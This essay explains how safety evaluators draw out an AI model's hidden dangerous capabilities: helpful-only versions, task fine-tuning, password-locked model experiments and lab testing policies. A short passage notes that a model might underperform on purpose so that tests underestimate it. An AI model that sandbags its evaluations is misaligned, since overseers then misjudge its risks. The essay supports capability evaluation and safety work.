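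Evaluators concerned about malicious users can compare themselves with those users. If a hundred full-time specialists fail to get a dangerous result, a few amateurs with the same access and methods will probably fail too. But no company can hire a team to match everyone who might work on a published model for years, using methods not yet invented. A company that keeps the weights private can at least repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results change.

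A model might also do better in use than in the test because something in the test held it back. One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. This should work well if the model is generally reluctant to help with harmful tasks, because that reluctance would show up throughout the helpful-only training, which would mostly remove it. The remedy is less reliable when the obstacle affects only one kind of task.

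The other remedy is to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. The argument that the resulting score is close to an upper limit has three steps:

1. Whatever lowers the score on the test tasks also lowers it on the training tasks.
2. Training penalizes the worse answers.
3. Training therefore removes the obstacle, on the test tasks as well.

The first step can fail when there are few tasks. If an evaluator has ten, trains on five and tests on the other five, an obstacle found in only one of the test tasks never comes up in training. The evaluator could make the two sets more alike, but then training may teach the model the skill, and the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do before. When estimating an upper limit, it is safer to overestimate than to underestimate, but a large enough overestimate makes the test useless. For example, training on a billion tokens of virology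 papers would probably raise almost any model's score on a virology exam, so the exam would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

The second step fails when the demonstrations are poor. A model that learns to imitate them may abandon its own better method, much as Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models learned mistakes from Llama 7B. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem, but on tasks beyond human skill there may be no reference answers to check against, and human graders may not notice that the model could have done better. Evaluators can partly compensate by taking more time, since a person can spend a week checking or improving what a model wrote in five minutes.

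The third step fails when the training is too limited. Training only the last four layers can't repair a fact lookup that fails in the frozen layers, so a low score doesn't rule out a higher one from training all the layers. A handful of expensive demonstrations may also be too few. Some abilities, such as learning from experience over a month-long task, may not improve at all with this kind of training when every training example is short.

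A model could also underperform on purpose, in which case even a careful test might greatly underestimate it.

Experiments with password-locked models can show how often a method recovers an ability, but only up to the score the model reaches with the password. These experiments don't measure how much the same method misses in a model whose best possible score is unknown.

Fine-tuning results can therefore support a claim about a model's limit only under stated conditions, such as "no known method got this model above 64% with up to 10,000 examples". A flat curve like Model A's is better evidence for such a limit than one low score, but it doesn't prove that the curve would stay flat with more examples. Model B, for instance, gained only 6 points from its first 100 examples but 22 from the next 9,900.

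### What laboratories and institutes do

OpenAI accepts that its tests don't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats this and adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that it had.

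How hard OpenAI's testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the access they expect malicious users to have. Under the 2025 framework, they should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work in steps). The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released".

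Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that all the leading companies should train versions of their models for specific dangerous tasks and test those versions. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. Fortune (2025) reported his criticism that the April 2025 update to OpenAI's framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

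System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show this in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and warns that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out behavior that the tests missed. OpenAI also corrected some scores for refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, but 90% if refusals and evasive answers counted as right. The model therefore exceeded OpenAI's warning level of 80% only after the correction.

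OpenAI calls the corrected score a conservative upper bound, but it bounds only the effect of refusals. The scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong answers. The adjustment doesn't account for wrong answers that better prompting or training might have corrected.

OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version on the most dangerous biological abilities. It did slightly worse than the released model at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better at predicting which animal cells certain viruses can enter (0.45 against 0.42). Refusals apparently weren't the main obstacle on these tasks. The comparison doesn't show what training on similar predictions would have achieved.

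Anthropic used a similar approach for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (September 2026) reports several scores on chemical and biological tasks from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered them. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also thinks weaknesses such as overconfident plans may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, removing the refusals may have reduced some of the model's abilities. The methods Anthropic lists for these tests include automated tests and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, but not fine-tuning for the tasks.

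Training a helpful-only version of a model is a form of fine-tuning, and it can give access to knowledge that refusals hide. It isn't aimed at any one task, so it may leave other obstacles in place, such as an unfamiliar question format or a fact that the model can state only in certain contexts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) recommends fine-tuning as the preferred method wherever evaluators can use it, and reports signs that combining methods works better than using one alone.

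AISI's protocol lists ways to improve a finished model's performance: better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticize each other. AISI cites research suggesting that such methods can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. None of the listed methods changes the model's weights, so a fair baseline for fine-tuning has to include them.

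METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous autonomy, published guidelines on elicitation in 2024, as part of a collection it labelled an early working draft. A summary by PulseAugur describes the aim of the guidelines as measuring what a model could do after some further improvement. Testers start with basic elicitation, then judge which of the remaining failures more effort could easily fix. They should also consider fine-tuning, especially if other people will be able to modify the model.

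### Who can train the layers

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, freeze some layers and train the rest, and the developer can't take the copies back. The relevant score for such a model is therefore the one it reaches after training that a capable outsider could afford.

Only the developer of a closed model can choose which layers to train. Customers can fine-tune the model if the developer sells that service, but the developer decides the method and what data to accept. Independent testers face the same limits unless the developer gives them more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a tester who can only send prompts to a model can't train it, and so can't repeat any of the layer experiments.

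One reasonable defense of testing closed models without fine-tuning is that users can't train them, so a score after fine-tuning doesn't describe what users can do with the model. The defense fails if someone steals the weights, or if the company later decides to release them or offer fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, either decision can require a new assessment. In October 2024, AISI also listed fine-tuning for a specific field and the launch of a fine-tuning service as reasons to test a model again.

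The same OpenAI framework has a weaker rule for models that the company fine-tunes itself. If the original model was below the "High" danger threshold, a fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect it to be significantly more capable. This rule is sensible if the first test came close to measuring the most the model can do. But if that test used only prompts, fine-tuning could take the model past the threshold, as it would for Model A if the threshold were 60%.

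Developers of open-weight models can try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that there is less to elicit. In October 2026, AISI reported that this works for protein models and affects mainly the intended knowledge, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. If the filter removed the knowledge completely, fine-tuning has to teach it again, which requires the missing data. If the filter missed some of it, much less training may be enough. To find out how much protection the filter gives, developers should therefore measure both the model's score before fine-tuning and how much data it takes to restore the ability.

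### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that elicitation and teaching differ only in degree. Both change the weights to make some answers more probable, and Li and Liu's boundary between them depends on the budget. Even the clearest examples of elicitation add some information, if only about which answer format to use.

There is no sharp boundary between eliciting an ability and teaching one, but the distinction is still useful because the amount of information required can differ enormously. According to *Bits That Count*, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. If one model needs a single example to become dangerous and another needs 100,000, a safety team has good reason to treat them differently.

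The amount also depends on what a model knew beforehand, as Donoway and colleagues found when they taught a model a related skill first. That training also shifted the point at which a small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning, measured in bits per parameter, by more than a factor of ten. This result is evidence that "elicitation" is connected to earlier knowledge and is not only a name for quick learning.

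EDL measures the amount imperfectly, and some cases, such as Mehri and Schütze's animal emblems, fall between new capability and access to old knowledge. An evaluator doesn't have to force such a case into either category, because the curve shows what score the model reaches and how much training it takes to get there.

The amount of training needed to bring out an ability can also fall after it is measured. Better training methods may need only 100 examples where earlier ones needed 10,000, and a later model may show the same ability in response to an ordinary prompt. An evaluator who finds that an ability takes a lot of training to bring out should record the methods and the date, and measure the curve again when the model or the methods change.
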